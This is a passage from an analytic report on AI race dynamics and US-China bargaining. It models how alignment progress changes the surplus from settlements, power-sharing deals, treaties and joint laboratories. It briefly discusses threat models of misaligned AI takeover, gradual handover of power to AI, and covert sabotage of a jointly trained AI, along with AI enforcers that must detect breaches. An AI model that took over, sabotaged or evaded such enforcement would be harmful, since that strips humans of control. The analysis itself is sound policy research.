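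But the laggard has to believe the promise. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. They find two main problems. An aggressive government might gain so much from domination that it would make the same promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it. A sincere government may be replaced, or may change its mind once it has overwhelming power. The usual penalties for breaking a promise seem too small. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them.

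A promise is therefore poor evidence of the leader's intentions if the leader gives up little by making it, compared with what it stands to gain. Patell and Guest put more weight on actions that would make domination difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted it. (Building an AI that enforces the promise might be one.) Such actions are technically harder, and the most effective may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

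They are more hopeful about a laggard that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether the United States would abuse it. Reassurance then only has to make war look like the worse option until the balance of power changes again. But success in alignment would probably remove some of that uncertainty. A leader can restrain itself more safely at about the time its rival needs more proof of that restraint, so it would do better to start reassuring its rival before its own victory looks certain.

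### Dangers at home

Alignment may increase the danger to the winner's political order. A coup normally needs willing soldiers and officials, and perfectly obedient AI could replace them. Katzke and Futerman therefore want a superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They doubt that a hurried, secret project would have time to work out those principles.

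Suppose the model has no risk of war or misalignment, but racing has a 20% chance of leaving the prize in the hands of a small group. If a slower, more open settlement lowers that chance to 5%, the surplus is 0.15 for everyone outside the group.

A race could concentrate power at home, but the people who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power. A legislature or a rival agency has good reason to fear a project controlled by the president or by one company, but the president and the company may see that control as an advantage. It also isn't clear that foreign governments would make concessions in a settlement to protect each other's constitutions. Concentrated power at home is a reason for citizens to oppose a race, but it gives states a reason to settle only where citizens, legislatures or competing factions can force their leaders to take their concerns into account.

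In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, and alignment by itself removes only takeover by misaligned AI. The other four are misuse, preventive war, rapid change that breaks one institution after another, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems, even if each system does what somebody wants. Legislation, public debate and cultural adjustment might reduce these risks, but they take years, and a country in a race can't wait for them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest that some of the risks may move in opposite directions, since catastrophic misuse may become more likely if people learn that an AI takeover is unrealistic.

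### What is left of the problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman's central claim is that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Two states in a trust dilemma therefore need only enough inspection to be fairly confident in each other, while in a prisoner's dilemma they also need a way to punish cheating.

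One of their examples shows how much this depends on the danger of the technology. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, but it would hold back if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

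Suppose that alignment research cuts the risk of losing control from 10% to 2%. Inspectors would then have to keep the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 2% instead of 10%, which is far harder. If building also carried a 10% risk of ruinous war, that limit would rise to about 12%. The risk of war can therefore support most of the trust that used to depend on the fear of misalignment. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of conflict might even be enough to enforce an agreement by itself.

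These states care only about survival. If they also want to win, the race is a trust dilemma only above a minimum level of danger. By the threshold in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a state that considers ruin four times as bad as winning is good will keep a mutual pause only if breaking it carries more than a 20% risk of ruin. With the risk of war, w, held at 0.1, better alignment that lowers r from 0.40 to 0.10 cuts the total risk from 46% to 19%. The race becomes safer, but it also changes from a trust dilemma to a prisoner's dilemma because the risk is now below the threshold.

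Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at a trust dilemma through a different argument. They start with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assume and revise them in three steps. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
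| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Doubts that the winner could dominate its rivals, together with the benefits of cooperation, turn the race into a trust dilemma, and both could remain even if alignment were perfect. The dangers of a race, including misalignment, don't have this effect, because each state still does better by racing after the first revision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a developer would need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and that rivals could prevent this by copying, stealing or sabotaging its work.

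If they are right, however, the argument from war is weaker, because a laggard that can catch up after losing has much less reason to risk a nuclear war to avoid defeat. Rivals would be unlikely to fight desperately to prevent a temporary victory unless they were mistaken about what it would bring.

### Close races and a joint laboratory

In early 2025, DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) took this as a reason for the two countries to cooperate, while many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. If one runner begins half a mile from the finish and the other at the starting line, the one ahead may reasonably run. If both are at the starting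 line and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

This argument depends on the chance of losing and on risk aversion, not on misalignment. A nearly even race makes both victory and ruin likely, a gamble that risk-averse rivals would want to avoid. Goldstein and Salib recognise that an AI race may have momentum, meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. A clear leader then has reason to race harder. But two nearly level rivals still gain little from extra effort, because the first steps ahead are worth the least and the other side can match them.

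The simple model supports this only in part. Without risk aversion, its total surplus is the same whether the leader's chance of winning is 50% or 90%, but the division changes because a leader with a 90% chance will demand nearly everything. In a close race, both sides can accept an equal split, which is easier to write into a treaty than a split based on a disputed estimate of who is ahead.

A month later, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposed a way to make such a split. Disarmament would sacrifice too much, they argue, because the models with the greatest military uses would also cure diseases and create wealth. Software can be copied at almost no cost, so the leader could instead let the laggard catch up at any time by sharing its model, but neither country would trust the other to share its best one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two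 governments to merge leading laboratories from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the new laboratory enough money, talent and computing power to remain the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since the same model is far more useful to a country that can run 10,000 times as many copies.

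Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to reduce the risk of rogue AI too, but they say that each country would face an existential threat from the other's AI even if the systems were controllable. Countries could therefore still have a reason to adopt the proposal if they stopped fearing misalignment. Progress on alignment might even help, because each government could hand over a powerful model with less worry that the other would lose control of it.

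The weak point is the requirement that the joint laboratory stay ahead. Each country would receive the laboratory's best model and could secretly build on it. Inspectors would have to look for a hidden project that could overtake the laboratory much faster than one starting from scratch. Equal computing power would also be a large concession from whichever country had more. Power would still be concentrated, because two governments would share the best AI in the world and few people would be in charge of it.

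### When a rival's victory seems worse

Many supporters of a race accept most of these dangers but still think that losing to an authoritarian rival would be worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this view to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes a version of the argument. In its model, a catastrophe that would hit every player appears in all of their payoffs, so it cancels out of the decision to race and leaves the fear of coming second as a reason to race.

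That is a good reason not to stand aside while a rival races, but it doesn't justify refusing a settlement, because a settlement that works also stops the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. They think no rival is certain to race, and that when one state races, its rival becomes more likely to do so.

Fear of defeat can make a settlement more valuable. Suppose there is no risk of misalignment or war, but defeat is as bad for each side as victory is good. Racing is then worth 0 to the two sides combined, because the winner's gain equals the loser's loss, while sharing the prize is worth 1. The surplus from settling is therefore 1, whereas it would be 0 if defeat were worth 0 to the loser.

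Dread of defeat does change how much risk of cheating a state can tolerate. In an even race, a state offered half the prize should accept if the chance that its rival will cheat and win is below 33%. A leader with a 90% chance of winning, offered 90% of the prize, should accept only if that chance is below about 5%. However terrible defeat would be, these limits can't exceed the state's chance of losing the race, which is 50% in the first case and 10% in the second. The supporters' reply is therefore strongest for a clear leader that doubts its inspectors. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but each fears that the other will exploit a pause.

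Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States build a healthy lead in AI, use part of it to work on alignment if necessary, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack before the lead became decisive, and that Washington would still care about a safety regime afterward. They add that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have made them complacent about nuclear weapons. If so, the leading country would be least interested in negotiating just when Aschenbrenner's plan called for talks to begin.

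## An early deal to share power while the winner is unknown

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to negotiate once its lead is secure. Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argues for the opposite order in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Moorhouse thinks the United States and China would both gain by agreeing to share future resources while neither knows which of them will win, because the eventual winner will have no reason to share. Such a deal works like insurance, in that each country gives up its best outcome to avoid its worst, so it could be worth making even if nobody feared misalignment.

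### Why half is worth more than an even chance of everything

In Moorhouse's example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both countries have logarithmic utility, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of an amount is its base-10 logarithm, which is 4 for 10,000 units and 0 for 1 unit.

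A country with a probability p of winning therefore expects a value of 4p from the race. Its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it would value as much as this gamble, is 10^(4p) units. At even odds that is only 100 units, while an equal split would give each country 5,000. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country has received its certainty equivalent:

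10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the laggard will accept | Surplus, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

In the simple bargaining model, half of the proceeds was worth half as much as the whole, and the total surplus from a deal was the same whoever was ahead. If the countries are risk-averse, half is worth more than that, and the surplus is largest when the race is even, as Goldstein and Salib argued without quantifying it. Some deal would benefit both countries unless one is nearly certain to win, but the terms become very unequal as the leader's odds improve. Both will accept an equal split only if neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. A leader with a 99% chance insists on at least 91% of the proceeds.

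Whether governments are this risk-averse depends on what they want. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and rich could get nearly all of that from a small share of the future's enormous resources, so logarithmic utility might describe it fairly well. A government that wants to spread its political system as widely as possible would care much more about the difference between getting half of those resources and getting all of them. If both governments valued resources in proportion to the amount, the surplus in this example would disappear.

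### Adding the risk of misalignment

Moorhouse leaves misalignment out of the example. To add it, suppose that a race ends in catastrophe with probability r, that a catastrophe leaves each country with 1 unit, and that a settlement carries no such risk. Racing is then worth 4p(1 − r) to the leader and 4(1 − p)(1 − r) to the laggard. The next table is this report's own extension of the example and gives the surplus as a share of the 10,000 units.

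| Leader's chance of winning | r = 0.3 | r = 0.1 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| 95% | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| 99% | 94% | 63% | 9% |

The argument that progress on alignment weakens the incentive for a deal is much stronger when one side is a clear favourite. If two countries are evenly matched, removing a 30% risk of catastrophe makes almost no difference to their incentive to settle, because the risk of losing to the other is already reason enough. A leader with a 99% chance of winning has little to fear from its rival, so its reason to settle is almost entirely to avoid catastrophe. In that case, successful alignment research removes most of the surplus from a deal.

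These figures assume that the settlement carries no risk, which overstates its benefit. If the race risk is 10% and the settlement risk is 5%, the surplus with a 99% leader is 44% instead of 63%. If the two risks are equal, the surplus is 9% however high they are. As in the simple model, the surplus depends on the gap between the two risks.

Logarithmic utility also makes the countries extremely cautious. Once the race risk is above about 7.5%, even a leader certain to beat its rival would accept half of everything in exchange for safety. Officials who would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind are clearly less cautious than this. In a simpler example, Moorhouse values an amount at its square root, which implies milder risk aversion. Lowering the race risk from 30% to zero then cuts the surplus from 75% to 49% at even odds, and from 52% to 2% when the leader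 has a 99% chance of winning. Under this assumption, alignment weakens the incentive to settle in an even race too, but the surplus there remains large.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a country that expected nothing after a catastrophe would refuse to race, however small the risk. Giving the country 1 unit instead avoids this, but it also makes extinction no worse than defeat. If extinction is worse, the surplus will fall more slowly than in the table as the race becomes safer.

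### What the rivals lose by waiting

Moorhouse also offers a proof that both sides should expect the surplus to shrink. It starts from the fact that rational people with the same information can't expect their estimates to move in a particular direction. If the two countries agreed that the leader had an 80% chance of winning but expected to say 85% next month, they should say 85% now. Mathematicians call an estimate whose expected future value equals its current value a martingale.

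The rest of the proof follows from the fact that the surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance towards even. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 80%, and news will soon change it to either 70% or 90% with equal probability. The surplus is 84% of the total now, and the news will change it to either 94% or 60%, an average of 77%. By Jensen's inequality, any news about who will win similarly lowers the average surplus.

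The leader may still want to wait. If the countries always split the surplus equally, the leader gets 5,789 units by signing now. If it waits for the news, it gets either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values at 6,091. The laggard gets 4,211 by signing now and values waiting at only 3,759. But as Moorhouse points out, the laggard can offer the leader a larger share to sign early. If it offers an extra 400 units, both countries do better than they would by waiting.

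This example also suggests that a short delay harms the countries much less than the fall in the surplus makes it seem in the proof. The average surplus falls by 724 units, but the countries still have all 10,000 to divide after the news. Most of the fall is an increase in what they can demand. By waiting, they lose certainty about the terms, which is worth about 150 units to them, or 1.5% of the total. Delay does great harm only if it lasts until they know who has won, when the winner has no reason to sign and the loser is left with 1 unit.

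Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described the same problem in markets, showing that risk-averse people might pay somebody who knew the future to keep quiet until they had finished trading. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, gives a medical example. In a survey of families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, 57% of those interviewed declined a free genetic test, partly because they might lose their health insurance. News does not harm people in this way if they have already bought insurance.

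Hirshleifer made an exception for information that helps people produce more, because that gain can outweigh the loss of insurance. A new alignment method fits this exception because it makes it more likely that there will be a prize to share, whereas news about who will win the AI race only changes how much of the prize each rival can expect. Rivals could reasonably dread news about the winner and welcome a new alignment method, even though both reduce the surplus from a deal.

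Moorhouse's deals don't require the two sides to disagree about the odds, and disagreement can prevent a deal. If each country is 95% sure that it will win, their minimum demands total more than 12,600 units. They can agree only if neither is more than about 92% sure, which still leaves far more room for overconfidence than the simple model did. With a race risk of 10%, they could agree even if both were certain of winning. Hirshleifer compares people with opposing beliefs to racehorse owners. Knowing which horse is fastest is worth much less than the cost of a race, but owners who are each sure their own horse will win will gladly share that cost.

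Another reason to prefer early terms, according to Moorhouse, is that they are likely to be fairer. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society. Harsanyi argued that they would choose the rules with the highest total welfare, suitably weighted, while Rawls thought they would protect the worst off. On either view, two countries that knew nothing about their chances of winning would choose something close to an equal split, whereas after the race the terms would depend on what the winner could take by force.

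The likely winner of the AI race is already fairly clear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both governments took that to mean a 90% chance of an American victory, splitting the surplus from a deal equally would give the United States 70% of everything. China would get 30%, well under half but far more than it would expect from the race.

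### Whether to settle while fear is high

In the second table, a leader with a 99% chance of winning will accept 6% of the total when the race risk is 30%, but insists on 37% when the risk is 10% and 91% when it is zero. It therefore seems sensible for anyone who wants a settlement to get the leader to sign before alignment research succeeds.

Moorhouse's proof doesn't establish this, because it concerns beliefs about something the research doesn't change. It would apply to news about how dangerous a particular system already is. If a leader with a 99% chance of winning put the race risk at 20% and was about to learn that it was either 10% or 30%, the expected surplus would fall from 85% to 79%. But alignment research can make the system itself less dangerous, and rivals may be able to foresee this. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a year of safety research at the usual rate lowers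 the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds, and half of that learning needs no computing power set aside for it. If capabilities don't advance too fast, everyone can expect the race risk to fall, and the surplus with it.

This fall in the surplus leaves the rivals better off, unlike a fall caused by news about the winner. When the risk drops from 30% to 10%, the certainty equivalent of the race rises from 592 units to 3,664 for a leader with a 99% chance of winning. Keeping the surplus as large as possible would require opposing alignment research, which would leave both countries worse off.

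A leader that foresees the progress will also be less generous while the danger is high, because it can wait and race later. If it expects to keep its lead, it will compare any offer with the 3,664 units it could get from the safer race, not with the 592 it would get from racing now. The laggard therefore gains little bargaining power from a danger that everyone expects to pass.

Waiting lowers the leader's chance of winning if the laggard catches up in the meantime. If that chance fell from 99% to 77%, the safer race would be worth no more to the leader than the dangerous one. In the simple bargaining model, where the leader starts with a 70% chance and the race risk falls from 40% to 10%, waiting stops being worthwhile if the leader's chance falls below 47%. Fear should therefore produce the best terms for the laggard when the leader can't wait without losing its position, or hasn't noticed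 how fast safety research is improving.

A pause in development would remove much of that pressure by letting the leader wait without losing ground. A laggard that wants a share of the future would do better to ask for it in the same treaty as the pause. If it agrees to the pause first and asks for a share later, the leader may by then be both safe and confident.

### Whether the leader will stay

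Suppose the laggard gets its generous terms anyway. In the simple model's dangerous race, the leader and laggard agreed to split the surplus equally, which gave the leader 63% of the proceeds. Alignment research then lowers the race risk to 10% and the settlement risk to 5%. The leader's expected payoff is now 0.60 if it stays in the agreement and 0.63 if it races, so it will leave unless leaving would cause it some other loss of at least 0.03.

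The two sides could also avoid a race by renegotiating. The leader would stay in the deal for a 66% share, and the laggard would still gain by conceding that much, because the remaining 34% of the proceeds under the agreement is worth 0.32 to the laggard, compared with 0.27 from racing. If they can renegotiate easily, the early deal will change instead of collapsing, but then the laggard will keep its better terms only as long as the danger lasts.

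Alignment progress also makes secret cheating more tempting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two blocs that can break an agreement and restart the race. The one that breaks it first becomes more likely to win, but both lose the reduction in risk. The agreement is more stable if it removes more of the danger, or if breaking it gives a smaller head start. In the simple model, a leader with 63% of the proceeds would break the agreement in the dangerous case only if that raised its chance of winning to at least 95%. After the alignment progress, it would do so for a 67% chance, which is lower than its chance at the start. The laggard, which starts with a 30% chance, would have needed at least 55% before the progress and needs only 39% after it.

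Risk aversion makes an early deal much more durable. In Moorhouse's example, a leader with a 99% chance of winning and a race risk of 30% would get 53% of the total from an equal split of the surplus. It would keep to the deal until the race risk fell below about 6%. A leader with a 90% chance would get 52% and would keep to the deal even if the risk fell to zero. However, its chance of winning may not stay at 90%, and with no risk of misalignment, it would want to leave once that chance rose above about 93%.

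Like Patell and Guest, Moorhouse doubts that sanctions or a bad reputation would restrain a country confident of taking almost everything. One remedy is for both countries to grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far ahead and each can punish the other's small breaches. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The technology needed for a decisive breach might be easy to build up in secret. Moorhouse is still hopeful on balance, partly because advanced AI may be able to enforce terms that no court could.

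International law gives limited help to a leader that wants to leave the deal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke discusses, a state can leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only under narrow conditions. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for its consent, the change must radically transform its remaining obligations, and the parties must not have foreseen the change. After an alignment breakthrough, a leader might meet the first condition if the treaty was based on fear of misaligned AI, but it would have trouble meeting the last if the parties had openly expected alignment research to succeed. The drafters could make this exit harder by stating in the treaty that they expect the danger to fall and intend the sharing to continue afterwards.

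Many treaties, such as the ABM Treaty on missile defences, let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state leading in AI could hardly claim that safer AI had endangered its interests, but it could cite some other event, and its rivals would have no court that could stop it.

### A promise to the loser

Rivals could also keep racing but agree in advance on how the winner will treat the loser. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they win. It gives the same reason as Moorhouse, that a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of having them all.

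Suppose each country promises to give the other a tenth of the 10,000 units if it wins. The winner then keeps 9,000 and the loser gets 1,000 instead of 1. At even odds and without misalignment risk, this raises the certainty equivalent of the race from 100 units to 3,000 for each country. For a leader with a 90% chance of winning, it rises from 3,981 to about 7,200. A leader would refuse the deal only if its chance of winning were above about 98.5%.

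The race risk, r, doesn't affect that limit. A promise to share is worthless after a catastrophe, and so is victory, so a higher r lowers the value of racing by the same proportion with or without the promise. If the promises don't change how dangerous the race is, progress on alignment doesn't weaken the incentive to exchange them. A promise from the winner can't replace an agreement to slow down, because it doesn't directly reduce the risk of catastrophe. But rivals could still exchange promises when they are too far apart, or too confident in their own safety work, to agree on a slower pace.

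A deal to share power may also make the teams race more carefully. With logarithmic utility and no promise to share, defeat is as bad as the catastrophe in this example, so enmity is 1. The promise lowers it to about 0.24. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, with m at 1.5, would run a 25% risk of disaster if enmity were 1 and no risk if it were 0.24. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that, in its model, sharing enough of the prize can deter players from deploying too early, but fear of the catastrophe can't. It recommends sharing to support agreements that restrict research, which become unstable near the end of the race, when one side could suddenly break out.

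An aggressive government would make the same promise and break it, which is the problem Patell and Guest raised about a leader's reassurances. Here, though, the winner would lose little by keeping its promise. If its utility is logarithmic, handing over a tenth of the prize reduces the value of victory by about 1%. The governments with the most to gain from such promises would therefore also find them easiest to keep. A winner that valued every unit equally would lose 10% of the value of victory, and would probably have been less interested in making the promise.

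### Deciding too early

Moorhouse takes most seriously the objection that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Some regret is unavoidable, because insurance looks bad in hindsight to anyone who didn't need it. It would be worse if a country later realised that it had reasoned poorly even given what it knew when it signed. Societies bar children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts for much the same reason.

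People's agreement about values today may also be a poor guide to what they will want later. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that moral views look similar now partly because people have reflected so little. Nearly everybody wants more health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of both, they may disagree much more about what to do with them, and different AI advisers might lead them further apart. A treaty signed by today's governments could therefore bind people with very different values. This is also a reason not to let one government control everything, since no rival would be left to counter its mistakes. Moorhouse favours deals between great powers partly because they would preserve more than one set of values.

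Early deals could also be unfair from the start. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people had no experience of shares and were struggling with very high inflation, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Individuals might sell their claims on the future just as cheaply. The United States and China would have better advisers, but an agreement between them would leave out every other country. Moorhouse's general argument for such deals is that they help the people who make them and hurt nobody else. This is harder to accept when two governments are dividing resources that belong to neither of them.

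Moorhouse proposes several safeguards. The parties might have to show that they understood what they were signing. A rule could limit how much of the future anybody may commit, for example to a tenth of each person's eventual claim, or restrict what owners may do with the resources. Impartial judges, perhaps with help from AI, could cancel a deal that was clearly foolish given what the parties knew at the time. The limit on commitments looks the most useful for great powers, because in the example a promise of only a tenth gives each country 60% of the certain value of an equal split. The power to cancel deals is riskier, because a winner will always have a strong incentive to claim that the deal was a mistake, and judges would have to tell a real mistake from ordinary regret.

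An expiry date is the most familiar protection. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that states use fixed terms more when the future is more uncertain and they are more risk-averse. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) reports that more than 80% of the economic agreements in a random sample had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2003) reports that states are more likely to plan a renegotiation when they are unsure how an agreement will divide its gains.

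That practice works badly for a deal meant to insure each side against losing the AI race, because the agreement could end just after one side has won, when the loser needs its protection. Moorhouse suggests an intermediate version in which the first deal covers only resources that will be useful within about 20 years, and the parties promise to negotiate about the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But Moorhouse also notes that the stronger side would dictate the new terms, and that both sides might race for a better position as the later negotiations approached.

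A limit on AI development is a better candidate for an end date. Finke reviewed past agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave before then. Finke recommends an initial term of five years for a cap on the computing power used in training. During the term, a new organisation would work out what progress on safety should allow the cap to rise. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the cap by two years or end the agreement.

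Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months. If the cap has a fixed end date, developers can spend its last months preparing to race.

Successful alignment research is therefore a good reason to relax a treaty's limits on development, but not to end its agreement to share the prize. Sharing matters most when the technology works and one country controls it.

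### A joint AI, or none for now

Moorhouse, posting as finm (2026), summarized the argument on an online forum in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, and readers raised other possibilities. One commenter, OscarD, feared that two rival powers expanding into space would threaten each other, fight, or waste resources in their hurry to claim them. OscarD preferred that the United States and China build one superintelligence together, with each having some influence over its decisions, but thought it would be even better if they agreed on a process of moral reflection and let the AI follow it to whatever conclusion it reached. Each government presumably believes that its own values are correct, so each might expect the process to vindicate them.

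This deal benefits from disagreement between the sides, which Moorhouse's deals don't need. That benefit might be fragile, because a government would have to hand over control before finding out whose values had won. Progress on alignment would make this kind of settlement easier to reach, because without it nobody could trust a joint AI to follow an agreed process.

Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, wondered why the parties should fix detailed terms. If they trusted a future judge to cancel a foolish deal, they could agree only on general principles and let wiser people or AIs work out a fair exchange later. That would avoid many early mistakes, but it would also give the eventual winner much more to dispute. A party that is behind and wants the deal as insurance would probably also want the terms to include a specific number.

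Michael Dickens thought that countries able to cooperate this closely should instead agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe. They could decide afterwards what it should do. In Moorhouse's example, a permanent ban would leave each country with the 10 units it has today. If both were equally likely to win the race, they would prefer the ban only if the race risk was above 50%. A leader with a 99% chance of winning would prefer it only if the risk was above about 75%. Countries would therefore stop supporting a permanent ban long before alignment research had made the race safe.

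Dickens's ban is temporary, which makes it much more attractive. Even if the countries simply raced once the technology was safe, each would expect the equivalent of 100 units at even odds, compared with 25 from racing immediately at a 30% risk. If a ban kept the odds even while the race risk fell from 30% to zero, the surplus from sharing would still be 98% of the total, so the countries could safely postpone talks on how to share power. But if one country began with a 99% chance of winning and kept it, the surplus would fall from 94% to 9% of the total, and the laggard would have very good reason to insist on its share before agreeing to wait.

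## Aligned AI as the enforcer of a settlement

A laggard with a written agreement to its share would still need a way to enforce it, because neither courts nor sanctions would make the leader comply. An AI that both sides trusted might be able to enforce the deal, but building one would require a great deal of progress on alignment. This is the strongest reply to the argument that such progress works against a settlement. Progress on alignment may weaken the motive for a deal and still make one more likely, by providing a way to enforce it.

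In the simple bargaining model, the safer race left a surplus of 0.05, while making and policing a deal cost 0.08. If an AI enforcer cut that cost to 0.03, the deal would be worth signing again, but with only 0.02 to spare. An ordinary deal in the dangerous race would have been worth more, even with only a 50% chance of holding (0.5 × 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.07). The reply is more convincing when rivals have other reasons to settle. With no risk of misalignment but a 10% risk of war, the surplus is 0.10, and the same cut in cost raises the net gain from 0.02 to 0.07.

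### Why great powers struggle to bind themselves

Armies are expensive and wars more so, which means that rival states could all gain by disarming and spending the money on something else. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay from 2026, starts from the question of why they don't. It credits its main idea, that AI could put an end to such rivalries, to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. (The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the tendency of a rising power and a declining one to end up at war.)

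A country that disarms first must rely on its neighbours' promises not to take advantage, which they can break. Wars break out for a similar reason, even though some settlement would nearly always suit both sides better. Countries hide how strong they are, which makes acceptable terms hard to find, and they can't bind their future governments. The essay takes these two obstacles from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. A rising power may sincerely promise restraint, but it will be free to break that promise once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Ukraine, for example, agreed in 1994 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia and others, and Russia invaded it twenty years later.

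Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. States have occasionally created such an authority over themselves. The essay's examples are the American states, which handed their armed power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union, which gave up parts of their sovereignty. Both examples are less encouraging than they look, because EU members kept their armies and the American federation had to fight a civil war to stop some states from leaving. Rival great powers have never trusted any institution with enough force to restrain them.

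According to the essay, AI could change this. People could put an AI in control of weapons, with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. No human institution can offer such guarantees. Countries unsure who would win a contest could then give up their hard power (their means of coercing others) in exchange for a guaranteed share of the future. The essay also describes another possible end to the competition, in which one country outgrows the rest before anyone makes a deal.

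### What the AIs and the humans would have to do

For the plan to work, AIs must be able to construct such a deal, and humans must trust them.

Conflicting goals need not prevent the deal. Two powers that want incompatible things should both prefer a lottery, weighted by their chances of winning, to a destructive fight. In the simple model with no misalignment and a 10% risk of war, a leader with a 70% chance of winning gets 0.63 from the race and 0.70 from the lottery, while the laggard gets 0.27 and 0.30. An enforcer would be needed mainly to make the loser of the lottery accept the result. The essay makes an exception for parties that value each other's losses for their own sake, since they have nothing to gain together, but describes this case as contrived. It seems less contrived for governments, because one that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rival will count much of the rival's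 gain from a deal as its own loss.

A country could also make a deal impossible by locking its own AIs into a refusal to bargain. A more likely difficulty is the enormous amount each side would have to check. Inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, doesn't by itself reveal how the model will behave. If the two sides train a new AI together, one of them might subtly sabotage it, and any tool for detecting sabotage would need checking too. The essay answers that verification can be sufficient without being perfect, and that very capable AIs could provide it by inspecting each other's weights, training a successor together, or keeping its weights in joint custody.

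The simple model gives a rough idea of how reliable the enforcer must be. Suppose the leader and laggard split the proceeds 63 to 37, as they did in the dangerous race. If one side breaks the deal and the enforcer misses the breach, that side is certain to win the race, though the race risk still applies. If the enforcer stops the breach, that side gets nothing.

| | Breaches the enforcer must stop to deter the leader | Breaches it must stop to deter the laggard |
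|---|---|---|
| Dangerous race | 5% | 45% |
| Safer race | 33% | 61% |
| No misalignment risk | 37% | 63% |

Enforcing a settlement gets harder as the technology gets safer, but an enforcer that stopped two in three breaches would be good enough even if the technology were perfectly safe.

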